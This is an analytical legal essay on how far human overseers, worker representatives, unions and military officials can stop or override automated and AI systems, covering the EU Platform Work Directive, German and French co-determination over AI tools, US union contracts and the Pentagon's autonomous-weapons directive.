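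The protection from dismissal has gaps too. Under Article 23, a courier who loses her account after exercising her rights only has to establish facts that suggest a link, and the platform must then prove that it had another reason. That rule covers only people who perform platform work, so an overseer in the platform's office may have to prove her employer's motive herself unless national law provides otherwise. The directive also leaves open whether a prohibited dismissal has no legal effect or merely entitles her to compensation. A state that chooses the first option would give her an immunity in Hohfeld's sense.

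It is also unclear whether the protection covers everyone who decides on closures. Article 10(2) covers people whom the platform has put in charge of "oversight and evaluation". A platform could assign closures to its fraud team and claim that the team manages accounts rather than overseeing software. A fraud analyst who rejected the software's recommendations could reasonably argue that this is what overriding means, but a carefully drafted national law would name both roles.

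### Explanation and review

Article 11 entitles the courier to an oral or written explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated decision-making system. The platform must name a contact person with whom she can discuss the decision. For the most serious decisions, such as closing her account or refusing to pay for completed work, the platform must also give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

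She can then ask for a review, and the platform must send her a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. Unlike the GDPR's one-month limit, this deadline has no extension for complex or numerous requests. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, compensate her.

The courier stays offline while she waits, however, unless national law suspends the closure. If she earns €80 a day, she would lose €1,120 in two weeks. The article does not require a different person to conduct the review, so the employee who closed her account might also reconsider it. The article's heading is "Human review", but its second paragraph does not specify who must conduct the review.

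Article 11 excludes self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediation, which has its own safeguards. The requirement that a human close the account does not exclude them.

### A thousand accounts and three reviewers

If a food-delivery platform's software flags 1,000 couriers in one day for renting out their accounts, three reviewers working eight hours each have about 86 seconds per courier, without breaks. In that time, a reviewer would have to open the file, compare the login photos, consider innocent explanations such as a new beard, and reach a decision. The platform also has to give written reasons for every account it closes.

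| Time per case | Cases three reviewers can decide in a day | Reviewers needed for 1,000 cases in a day | Working days for three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 11 | 3.5 |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 21 | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 72 | 42 | 14 |

Mistaken deactivations seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from another legal system, and fraud flags may be right more often than deactivations in general. But even if only a tenth of the flags in this example were wrong, 100 couriers would lose their income by mistake.

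The directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. The word suggests more than approving one, and a reviewer who selects 1,000 names from a list and clicks "close" has hardly made a decision about each person. A court could reasonably ask whether the reviewer saw the evidence or only a fraud score, whether she could contact the courier, and whether her manager expected a certain number of closures per hour. Time stamps and staffing levels would be useful evidence. A platform that assigns three people to 1,000 cases a day will struggle to show that it has enough staff for effective oversight.

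Instead of hiring 39 more people to give each case 20 minutes, the platform could send its reviewers only the 72 strongest cases each day and leave the other accounts open for the time being. Making the platform decide which suspicions are worth a person's time may be one of the rule's more useful effects. The platform might also rely on reviews to catch mistakes, but the same staff would have to do them. If 300 couriers asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, the reviews would use 100 of the 240 hours that the three reviewers work in a fortnight. If all 1,000 asked, the reviews would take 333 hours, and the platform would miss its deadline even if it closed no further accounts.

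Suppose the three reviewers refuse to close any accounts until they have more time, so all 1,000 couriers keep working. The reviewers have a decent claim to protection, because their function is to check cases properly and the platform has not provided enough staff to do it. If they refused in order to get a pay rise, they would be exercising their functions only in a very loose sense and would have to rely on strike law instead.

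In either case the platform can ask someone else. Twenty-one managers, at ten minutes a case, could clear the list in a day. They might lack the training that the directive requires of overseers, and a courier's lawyer would certainly raise this, but Article 10(5) does not expressly require it of the person who closes an account. If 900 of the flags are correct and each fraudulent account costs the platform €10 a day (invented figures), a two-day refusal costs €18,000, a small sum for a large platform.

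A refusal by reviewers could matter more if the platform wanted to remove 1,000 couriers for going on strike, because software alone could not lawfully close their accounts. Managers could still do it, but they would have to decide each case and give each courier written reasons by the day the closure took effect. A court could also order the platform to disclose its evidence. If three reviewers refused to take part, the strikers might still lose their accounts, but the reviewers' superiors would have to answer for the closures.

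### What representatives can and cannot block

Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before taking decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change how they use them. Article 13 borrows its definition of consultation from an older directive, under which it means an exchange of views and the establishment of dialogue. The representatives can therefore ask why the platform wants to cut a courier's ranking for rejecting orders, and they can propose an alternative. Once the consultation is over, the platform can introduce the change against their advice. (German and French law can give representatives stronger rights.)

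Consultation can still delay the platform. The representatives may choose an expert to help them if they need one to examine the system, and the platform must supply information early enough for them to prepare. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate, although the state may limit how often representatives can request an expert. A platform that wants new software running before the Christmas rush may prefer to concede a point rather than argue about the expert's report until January.

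That count may exclude much of the workforce because it covers only "workers", and the directive defines a platform worker as someone with an employment relationship. A platform with 4,000 self-employed couriers and 90 employees could therefore argue that it is well below the threshold. The couriers could respond by invoking the presumption of employment in Article 5, which applies where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them. If they succeeded, they could gain access to a paid expert as well as the minimum wage.

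Representatives of self-employed couriers have fewer rights than employed workers' representatives. Under Article 15, they can receive information about the systems and request reviews for the people they represent, but only to protect personal data, and they have no right to consultation. Where employed workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to tell them directly about planned changes but does not require anyone to ask for their views.

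Workers' representatives also take part when platforms evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect people, including their working conditions and equal treatment. If the evaluation finds that the system has infringed someone's rights, the platform must act, so it may be useful for a union to present its evidence during the evaluation. But the platform carries out the evaluation, and "involvement" does not give the representatives a veto over its conclusions.

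Article 11 may give representatives their best means of applying pressure, because it lets them request reviews on behalf of the people concerned, in accordance with national law or practice. A union with 500 members who object to the same software change could file all 500 requests itself, and the platform would have to send 500 reasoned replies within two weeks.

The directive makes such campaigns easier to organise. Couriers rarely share a workplace, so platforms must give them a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, and may not monitor what they write. Article 7 also bars platforms from using their automated systems to process personal data to predict whether people will join a union or take collective action, so a platform could not lawfully have its software identify likely strikers and send them fewer orders.

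Where data protection is at issue, data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11, and breaches can bring fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. These authorities already have some experience with platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. The duty to consult falls outside Articles 7 to 11, so each state sets its own penalties for ignoring it.

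### Four countries by the deadline

Lithuania adopted its law on 1 December 2026, one day before the deadline. Only Lithuania, Estonia, Italy and Slovakia complied in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect.

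The Lithuanian parliament passed its changes to implement the directive by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Its announcement, carried in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, said platforms would have to ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions, but did not mention protecting the overseers from dismissal. 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the new rules apply from January, which is about a month after the directive's deadline. In June, the government had been divided over whether a human or an algorithm should set the price of a ride or delivery (Savickas 2026, *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?*). The directive requires some transparency about how the software sets prices, but does not require a human to set them.

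Estonia's law requires platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The country's trade union confederation, EAKL (2026), complained in March that the draft contained no penalties for breaches. The ban on monitoring workers' messages appeared only in the draft's explanatory notes. Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) reported in August that Bolt and Wolt, two of the largest platforms in Estonia, expected no serious changes to their business.

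In April, Italy issued a first decree on fair pay and illegal digital hiring. The union CGIL (2026) called the decree's platform rules partial and full of gaps, particularly on employment status and the duty to inform workers. In July, the government sent parliament a fuller decree whose stated aims include human supervision. Slovakia's president signed a law on digital platforms in October. It requires platforms to notify the labour inspectorate of their activities and supply data on the number, earnings and hours of their workers, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026).

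These accounts focus on employment status, transparency and reporting, and none describes how the new laws protect an overseer. The exact wording of those laws determines who must prove the motive for an overseer's dismissal and whether she can get her job back.

At the start of December, Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft. The Bundesrat, its upper house, had called for one and suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly (Bronowicka and Kocher 2026, *Employees without Employers*). *A window of opportunity at risk* observes that the German debate has narrowed to questions of legal classification, leaving little attention for the people who would oversee the algorithms. The Czech Republic has a draft, and its main provisions are due to take effect in January 2027 (Szabová 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*).

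On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", but it does not appear to have opened proceedings yet against those that missed it. Proceedings normally begin with a letter of formal notice. When the Commission sent such letters over several other directives in September, it gave governments two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Fines can follow years later. In 2025, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its late whistleblower law, Simet and Bacciarelli note. Governments pay these fines to the EU, so couriers who lost their accounts in the meantime receive none of the money.

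### Extending the rules to every workplace

The recruiter would be much better off if Article 10(2) applied to logistics companies. She would have explicit authority to override the screener's rejections, and her employer could not punish her for using it. She would still lack sign-off power, because Article 10(5) covers people who already work through a platform, not rejected applicants.

In December 2025, the European Parliament requested a law on algorithmic management that would give overseers in other workplaces the same authority to override automated decisions, but might not protect them from retaliation. Copying the dismissal protection from Article 10(2) of the Directive would remove that doubt.

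Parliament cannot introduce such a law itself. The Commission was due to respond in its proposed Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* refers to "algorithmic management guidance" alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance would not give the recruiter a claim against her employer, so her protection depends largely on which parts end up in binding law. National governments could act without waiting, but as of May, Germany's did not plan to extend the directive's rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

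Unions have generally supported a binding law, while employers' federations have tended to argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing consultation rules are enough. Both sides can find support in the Platform Work Directive. The European Parliament and Council observed in its recitals that algorithms increasingly take over functions "that managers usually perform in businesses", such as scheduling and evaluating work. A warehouse picker whose software sets her pace has much the same complaint as a courier. But the recitals also describe platforms as a distinct way of organising work, in which people may have no direct contact with a human manager, whereas a warehouse picker usually has a supervisor she can talk to.

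The burden of extending the rules would depend heavily on their scope. A firm with 40 employees and a program that suggests shifts would find it burdensome to evaluate the program every two years and have trained people oversee it, and might go back to a spreadsheet. A law could exempt small firms or cover only serious decisions, such as dismissals and pay cuts. But if the exemption depended on how much the software influenced a decision, employers would have a reason to present their software as merely advisory. The Platform Work Directive partly avoids this problem by covering software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one.

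## Works councils and union agreements that can block an AI system

The recruiter in the CV-screening example oversees the screener only after her employer has decided to use it. In Germany, that decision may need the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. If the works council refuses, the recruiter has nothing to oversee until the two sides agree or a neutral body settles the dispute.

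A works council decides as a group, so the company cannot go from member to member until one of them signs. The company also cannot appoint a more agreeable council. German law forbids employers to disadvantage members because of their office, a protection the AI Act does not give overseers. But a works council cannot stop an AI system on its own, because the Works Constitution Act, in juris's English translation, bars it from interfering in management "by any unilateral action". If the company ignores the council, the council has to go to court.

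### How German co-determination works

Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act, the works council has a right of co-determination when an employer wants to introduce or use technology "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of its staff. This means the employer needs the council's agreement, not just its opinion. German courts read "designed" to cover any technology capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends.

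This covers a lot of software. The employers' association Südwesttextil, in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), tells its members that any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible falls under no. 6. The law firm CMS, in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot writing the minutes of a meeting, which lets others see who said what.

The CV screener scores applicants, who are not yet employees. But it probably also logs which recruiter opened each file, how long she spent on it and how often she overruled the score, and that log would be enough to require agreement.

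If the employer and the works council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each appoints the same number of members, and the labour court names an independent chair if they cannot settle on one. The chair abstains from the first vote. If that vote is tied, the chair joins a second one and decides the outcome if each side's members vote together. The committee might allow the screener but forbid the company from using the log to rate its recruiters.

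The committee's award replaces the missing agreement, so a works council can reject the employer's terms but cannot keep the screener out permanently if the chair sides with the employer. The employer must pay for the procedure and for an expert when the works council has to assess AI, because the Act treats expert advice as necessary in that case.

If a company switches the system on without waiting for the works council, the council can seek a preliminary injunction to prevent the rollout or suspend a system already in use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. The recruiter could then have good grounds to refuse her manager's order to restart the screener, without having to prove what "authority" means in the AI Act.

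The works council that brings the case must be the one that holds the right to consent. In *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), a local works council tried to stop its employer from having staff wear headsets without the council's consent or a conciliation award. Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) accepted that headsets through which managers can listen to staff are monitoring devices, even if they record nothing. But the local council lost because the right to consent belonged to the company's central works council.

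In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the same court also held that a works council can obtain an order ending a breach but not one undoing its consequences. For example, if a company used an unapproved system to choose staff for promotion, the works council could get the system switched off but probably could not use this claim to reopen the promotions.

These powers depend on having a works council. Many German workplaces have never elected one, so their employers need no agreement under section 87. Covington notes that staff who elect one later can still claim co-determination over an AI system already in use.

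### ChatGPT in Hamburg

In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council had no say over its employer's decision to let staff use ChatGPT. Schulke and Papke, lawyers at the firm Littler, write in *Germany* that they obtained the decision and that it was the first on the question. The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, had published guidelines encouraging staff to try AI tools. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council wanted a temporary injunction prohibiting both the tools and the guidelines.

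The employees used ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts they paid for themselves. The company had not installed it on its own systems and could not see what they typed. Browsers log the sites people visit, but SKW Schwarz explains that this logging was not specific to ChatGPT.

The ruling would not help the logistics company, which installed the screener itself and can read its logs. Buying company accounts for ChatGPT would also change an employer's position, because the employer might then have access to data about who used them.

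Works councils also cannot use co-determination to enforce data protection law in general. The Hesse regional labour court decided this in December 2024, in a dispute over a conciliation award on new software, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025). A council that thinks the screener keeps applicants' data too long can complain, but it cannot withhold consent on that ground alone.

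German employers want to narrow the right further. In a *Stellungnahme* for the federal parliament, the digital industry association Bitkom asked for no. 6 to cover only the actual use of data to monitor staff. The recruiter's log would then fall under no. 6 only if the company used it to assess her. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (September 2026) reported that employers found co-determination too slow and in some respects too extensive, and were pressing for reform.

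The governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects unions and employers to propose how, which they have not yet managed to do. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported in December that their umbrella organisations had agreed on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination.

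### Consultation in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their elected social and economic committee (CSE) before they introduce new technology. The employer must explain what it did with the committee's opinion but does not have to follow it. The consultation takes about one month, or two if the committee appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. If the committee has given no opinion by then, French law treats its opinion as negative, and the employer may go ahead.

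The committee has power because the company must wait for the consultation before deploying an AI system. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by CMS, recounts the case that established this rule for AI. A company told its committee in January 2024 about several planned AI applications. The committee repeatedly asked for a consultation and sued in June. The company opened one in September, but staff were already using some of the tools, so the committee went back to court.

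The company argued that it was only running a pilot, but on 14 February 2025 the court in Nanterre called the pilot a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. The order had a precedent in *Soc., 27 nov. 2024, n° 23-13.806* (2024), in which the Cour de cassation accepted suspension as an appropriate remedy when an employer skips a required consultation.

French courts have ruled on several more AI tools since then, and committees have won most of these cases.

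| Date | Court | AI tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | Nanterre | Several applications in a "pilot" | Suspension |
| 15 July 2025 | Créteil | Generative AI at a press group | Suspension |
| 2 September 2025 | Paris | New version of an HR chatbot | No consultation needed |
| 29 January 2026 | Nanterre | Software recording skills and generating CVs | Suspension |
| 10 February 2026 | Paris | Voluntary four-month trial of Copilot | No consultation needed |
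| 21 May 2026 | Paris Court of Appeal | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Suspension |

CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* covers the Créteil ruling, and its overview *Déploiement de l'IA* covers the chatbot ruling. The chatbot's new version used the same technology and added nothing likely to affect employees, so the Paris court saw no reason for a consultation.

But an employer may still have to consult when the new technology is similar to the old. In the January 2026 case, the IT company CS Group replaced one skills program with two others that did much the same. The Nanterre court's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* still required a consultation, because the company was extending the software from two business units to all its staff and planned to use the data in annual reviews. CMS considers some of the reasoning in these cases legally debatable.

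The Copilot trial was short and voluntary. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that the judge also found no specific tasks or jobs that the tool would change. If a trial is prolonged, however, the committee may again be entitled to a consultation before the tool becomes established.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal considered the case of a media company that had set rules for using ChatGPT and offered its editorial staff an assistant that transcribed recordings and suggested headlines. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) notes that the court found consultation necessary even though some employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The Hamburg works council might have done better under French law, where the test is how a tool affects people's work rather than whether it can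 monitor them, but it would have gained only a pause.

### What a delay is worth

The French committee can only delay an AI system, while the German works council can refuse it until a conciliation committee overrules the council. Both delay and refusal can be expensive for an employer.

Suppose the logistics company would save €8,000 a day by using its screener. A two-month French consultation (about 42 working days) would delay roughly €336,000 in savings. If German negotiations and conciliation took six months, they would delay about €1 million. The daily saving and the six months are invented. In an earlier example, a refusal by every trained overseer cost the company only €120,000 because it could train a replacement in fifteen days. A body that the employer cannot replace may therefore have more leverage than a team of overseers, at least before the system starts.

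The company also knows in advance how long a French consultation will last. If it begins in May, it can have the screener running by August, which leaves the committee with almost no leverage. A German employer needs an agreement or an award, and neither has a fixed date, so it can't plan around the works council as easily. It may accept a ban on using logs to rate recruiters to get an agreement signed early.

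Penalties can affect whether a company finds it worthwhile to comply. The Nanterre court ordered CS Group to open a consultation and suspend its software, with a penalty of €500 a day for disobeying either order, for at most 90 days, or up to €90,000 in total. A company that saves €8,000 a day by defying such orders might think the penalties worth paying, although a court could impose higher ones later and obstructing the committee can be a criminal offence. CS Group had already paused the rollout while it waited for the ruling.

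### What the AI Act adds

Once it applies, Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers, but it will give neither group a right to object. Covington lists administrative fines and court enforcement of the right to information as the consequences of a breach, whereas it lists injunctions for German co-determination.

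The notice may still help representatives who have stronger rights under national law. A German works council that learns of a screener in time can demand an agreement before the company switches it on. In a country where representatives can only ask questions, they will know about the system but may have no way to delay it.

Article 2(11) of the AI Act preserves these national differences by leaving states free to protect workers more strongly. An employer therefore cannot argue that complying with the Act removes the need for the works council's consent. France could turn its consultation right into a right of consent, but Article 2(11) does not require it to. The EU's rules for platform workers likewise require only that their representatives be informed and consulted.

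### Limits won by bargaining

American law has no equivalent of the German works council, so American unions have to win limits on automation in their contracts. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won such limits in a six-year contract that runs until 30 September 2030. It forbids fully automated terminals and fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce other new technology, but only through a process that includes job protections.

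The dockworkers had closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and they were ready to strike again on 15 January 2025. About 45,000 people worked under the contract, and shippers could not have rerouted most of their cargo at short notice. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly taken the union's side on automation. The union and the port employers reached a deal a week before the deadline.

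The Writers Guild of America won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. Studios may use AI, but they may not treat its output as literary material or source material, which prevents them from using an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios must tell writers when any material they give them is AI-generated. A writer can use AI with the studio's consent, but the studio cannot require it.

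The last of these terms gives each writer something the recruiter lacks, a right to refuse that the union can defend. The Guild's strength came from its control of a scarce kind of work. Late-night shows went off the air almost as soon as the writers went on strike, and most other American production stopped when the actors also went on strike in July.

The writers' contract expired on 1 May 2026, so the union had to bargain over its AI terms again. In Germany, either side can usually end an agreement on monitoring technology with three months' notice, but its terms continue to apply until a new agreement or award replaces them.

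### Who speaks for the applicants

One objection to relying on these rights is that they protect jobs and privacy at work, while the harm an AI system does may fall on the public. The dockworkers' ban would apply to an automated crane even if it were safer than a manned one. The screenwriters' contract gives writers the right to know when a studio has used AI, but gives viewers no such right. The works council's right under section 87(1) no. 6 depends only on whether the CV screener can monitor the recruiters, even if it wrongly rejects the forklift driver.

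Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, accepts part of this. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026), he writes that works councils do their best to limit AI's risks for their own workforces, but that standards beyond the individual company will be essential.

German law can protect outsiders in one respect. Under section 95, an employer's guidelines for selecting recruits need the works council's approval, even when the employer uses AI to draft them. A rule that marks applicants down for long gaps in their work history could well count as such a guideline. The works council could then reject it, and the driver would benefit without knowing that anyone had objected. But applicants do not elect the works council, so it might approve the rule in return for a promise that no recruiter will lose her job because of the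 screener.

Rules that protect staff can also help the public indirectly. A recruiter whose manager counts her overrides may hesitate to rescue the driver's application, so an agreement that forbids such counting also protects the driver. A works council could go further and consent only if the agreement lets overseers stop the screener without permission and bars the company from punishing them for it. The company might sign to avoid months of delay. If it refused, the conciliation committee might not be able to impose the whole clause, because it can make binding awards only on matters where the works council has a right of co-determination, and the power to stop a system to protect applicants may not be one of them.

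## What the US directive on autonomous weapons gives operators and commanders

Federal law forbids American soldiers to join a union that would bargain for them, so they cannot negotiate limits on automation as the dockworkers did. Any power they have over an autonomous weapon must come from military law or from the Department of Defense's own rules, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The directive lets a few senior officials keep certain weapons out of service. It requires training and a usable interface for the soldier at the controls, but gives that soldier no right to refuse.

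### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by what an operator still has to do once they are active. Suppose a captain orders a sergeant to use small attack drones to destroy enemy radar trucks in a valley.

If the drones are semi-autonomous, they may engage only targets that an operator has selected. The software can search the valley, rank the trucks it finds and steer a drone into one, but the sergeant has to choose the truck. She can also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, so one choice can lead to several strikes. She cannot choose "radar trucks", because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

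Autonomous drones can select and engage trucks by themselves once an operator has activated them. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, so the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the drones are not operator-supervised, she may have no way to call them back.

The sergeant therefore has something close to sign-off power over the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, and stop power over a supervised autonomous one. If the autonomous weapon is unsupervised, she may be able to refuse to cooperate only before launch.

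These categories poorly fit software that helps staff plan attacks. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. If planners use a program only to list targets, the department could decide that it is not a weapon system, and the directive would not apply. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

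### Human judgment without approval of each strike

The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like Article 14 of the AI Act, this is mainly a duty on the people who build the systems. The rule covers commanders and operators together without dividing the judgment between them, so the captain's decision to send the drones might be enough to satisfy it. The US government described "appropriate" as a "flexible term" in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon.

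No rule requires a human to approve each strike. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". He thinks it implies constant supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack.

Horowitz's main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. In his view, people exercise judgment when the commander authorises the gun's use and when the sailor switches modes. In automatic mode, nobody approves individual shots, and a ship that waited for approval might not survive.

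Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft where jamming has cut off communications. A commander authorises the attack, a pilot launches the missile, and after that nobody can override it. He compares this to existing radar-guided missiles and says the main difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison is convincing if the pilot fires at an aircraft already on the radar, but not when the pilot fires into an area where enemy aircraft might be, because the software then chooses the target, which a person would previously have done.

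The directive does require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions. This guarantees a technical ability, much like the AI Act's stop button. The directive leaves open whether the captain can forbid the sergeant to use those procedures, and it does not expressly require that the sergeant be able to deactivate a drone in flight. The department's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, are somewhat stronger because they call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

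Weapons must also complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either end the engagement or get more input from an operator. But a designer can satisfy this rule with a weapon that ends the engagement itself without contacting an operator.

The directive also requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The rule would therefore give little support to a sergeant who refused to launch because some risk of error remained.

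Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further input from an operator. Horowitz offers a charitable explanation, which is that officials confuse two meanings of the phrase. A human always authorises the mission, but a human need not take part in each engagement. The official's statement may be true in the first sense, but most people who hear it will probably picture somebody approving every strike. (How carefully operators check targets in practice is a separate question.)

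Nuclear weapons are an exception. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

### The officials who can keep a weapon out of service

The strongest refusal power in the directive belongs to senior officials in Washington. Before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve them. The same officials must approve the weapons again before the military fields them, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

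This is sign-off power. If one official refuses or never replies, the weapon lacks the approval it needs, and the directive's flow chart leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

Suppose each official is 90 per cent likely to approve a weapon, independently of the others. It would get through one round about 73 per cent of the time, and through both about 53 per cent. Officials who approved the weapon once will probably do so again, though. If the two who sit in both rounds never change their minds, the chance of passing both rises to about 66 per cent. (The 90 per cent is invented.)

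The officials must check seven points in each round. Before development, for example, they verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before use, they verify that training, testing and a legal review are complete. Horowitz calls this a simple checklist based on existing rules, and thinks any sound weapon should pass. But officials would have some discretion to refuse, because words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" call for judgment.

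The officials can approve or reject a type of weapon rather than a particular attack. Once they have approved the drones, the directive gives them no further say over whether a captain sends them into an empty valley or a crowded one, unless that use differs substantially from what they approved. They also cannot use this review to stop research, experiments or prototypes, which the directive does not regulate.

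Many weapons never need the extra approval.

| Weapon | Extra senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against a mass missile attack | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a deployed drone vessel against other drones | No |
| Autonomous device that disables equipment by non-lethal, non-kinetic means | No |
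| Supervised gun that defends a base by selecting people as targets | Yes |
| Drone that finds and attacks radar trucks by itself | Yes |
| Drone that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous attack | Yes |

The largest exemption from senior review is for semi-autonomous weapons. It gives developers a reason to have an operator choose the targets, because they then avoid two rounds of review. Commanders of the combatant commands, which run American operations, must also stay within the limits of the exemptions. For example, a commander would need specific approval before using an exempt ship-defence gun to hunt targets ashore.

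The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials involved can ask for a waiver, including one who supports a weapon that a colleague has refused. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment.

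All four officials also answer to the secretary of defense, and the president can remove any of them. They are in a similar position to the prosecutors in the Adams case, whose refusals lasted only until a superior signed the motion himself. A refusal in peacetime could still be very effective, because a weapon that takes ten years to develop can usually wait another month, and the deputy secretary may not want to justify calling a waiver urgent.

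It is hard to tell how often anyone has used this power, because the department does not appear to have published how many weapons have gone through the review or how many it has rejected. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has required an annual report on the approval and deployment of these weapons until the end of 2029, and it must now also receive notice of any waiver. These reports go to Congress, so the public may never see them.

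The review may also have stopped some weapons before anyone submitted them. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the original 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons, and he complains that such myths still hold back their development. If an engineer drops a project because she expects officials to reject it, the effect is the same as a veto, even though they never made a decision.

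### When a soldier may refuse

The sergeant can press the deactivation control if nobody has ordered her not to. If the captain orders her to launch or to leave the system running, and the order is lawful, wilfully disobeying it is a crime under the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The maximum penalty includes five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war.

The Manual for Courts-Martial, the military's rules for criminal trials, presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A soldier who disobeys it risks punishment, and her conscience or personal philosophy does not excuse her. A judge decides whether the order was lawful, usually long after she had to choose whether to obey. In *United States v. New* (2001), the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael New, a soldier who had refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform because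 he thought the order was illegal.

However, a soldier who obeys an order to commit a crime is guilty if she knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. In *United States v. Calley* (1973), a military court rejected an officer's defence that he had acted on orders when he killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

If the captain orders the sergeant to attack a truck that the sergeant can see is carrying wounded people and marked with a red cross, she must refuse. Refusing is legally much riskier if she only suspects that the software confuses radar trucks with bakery vans, and the captain has heard her concern and still orders the launch. The order might be reckless enough to be unlawful, but she would have to persuade a judge of that. If she refuses because she objects to any machine choosing whom to kill, she has no defence.

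Autonomy makes the duty to refuse unlawful orders harder to apply. When a captain orders an operator to activate autonomous drones, the software has not yet selected a target, so there may be no obviously unlawful strike for her to refuse. She could refuse if she knew that the drones could not tell soldiers from civilians and that the captain wanted to send them into a town. But she would need to know a good deal about how the software performs, and the captain or the manufacturer may know more than she does.

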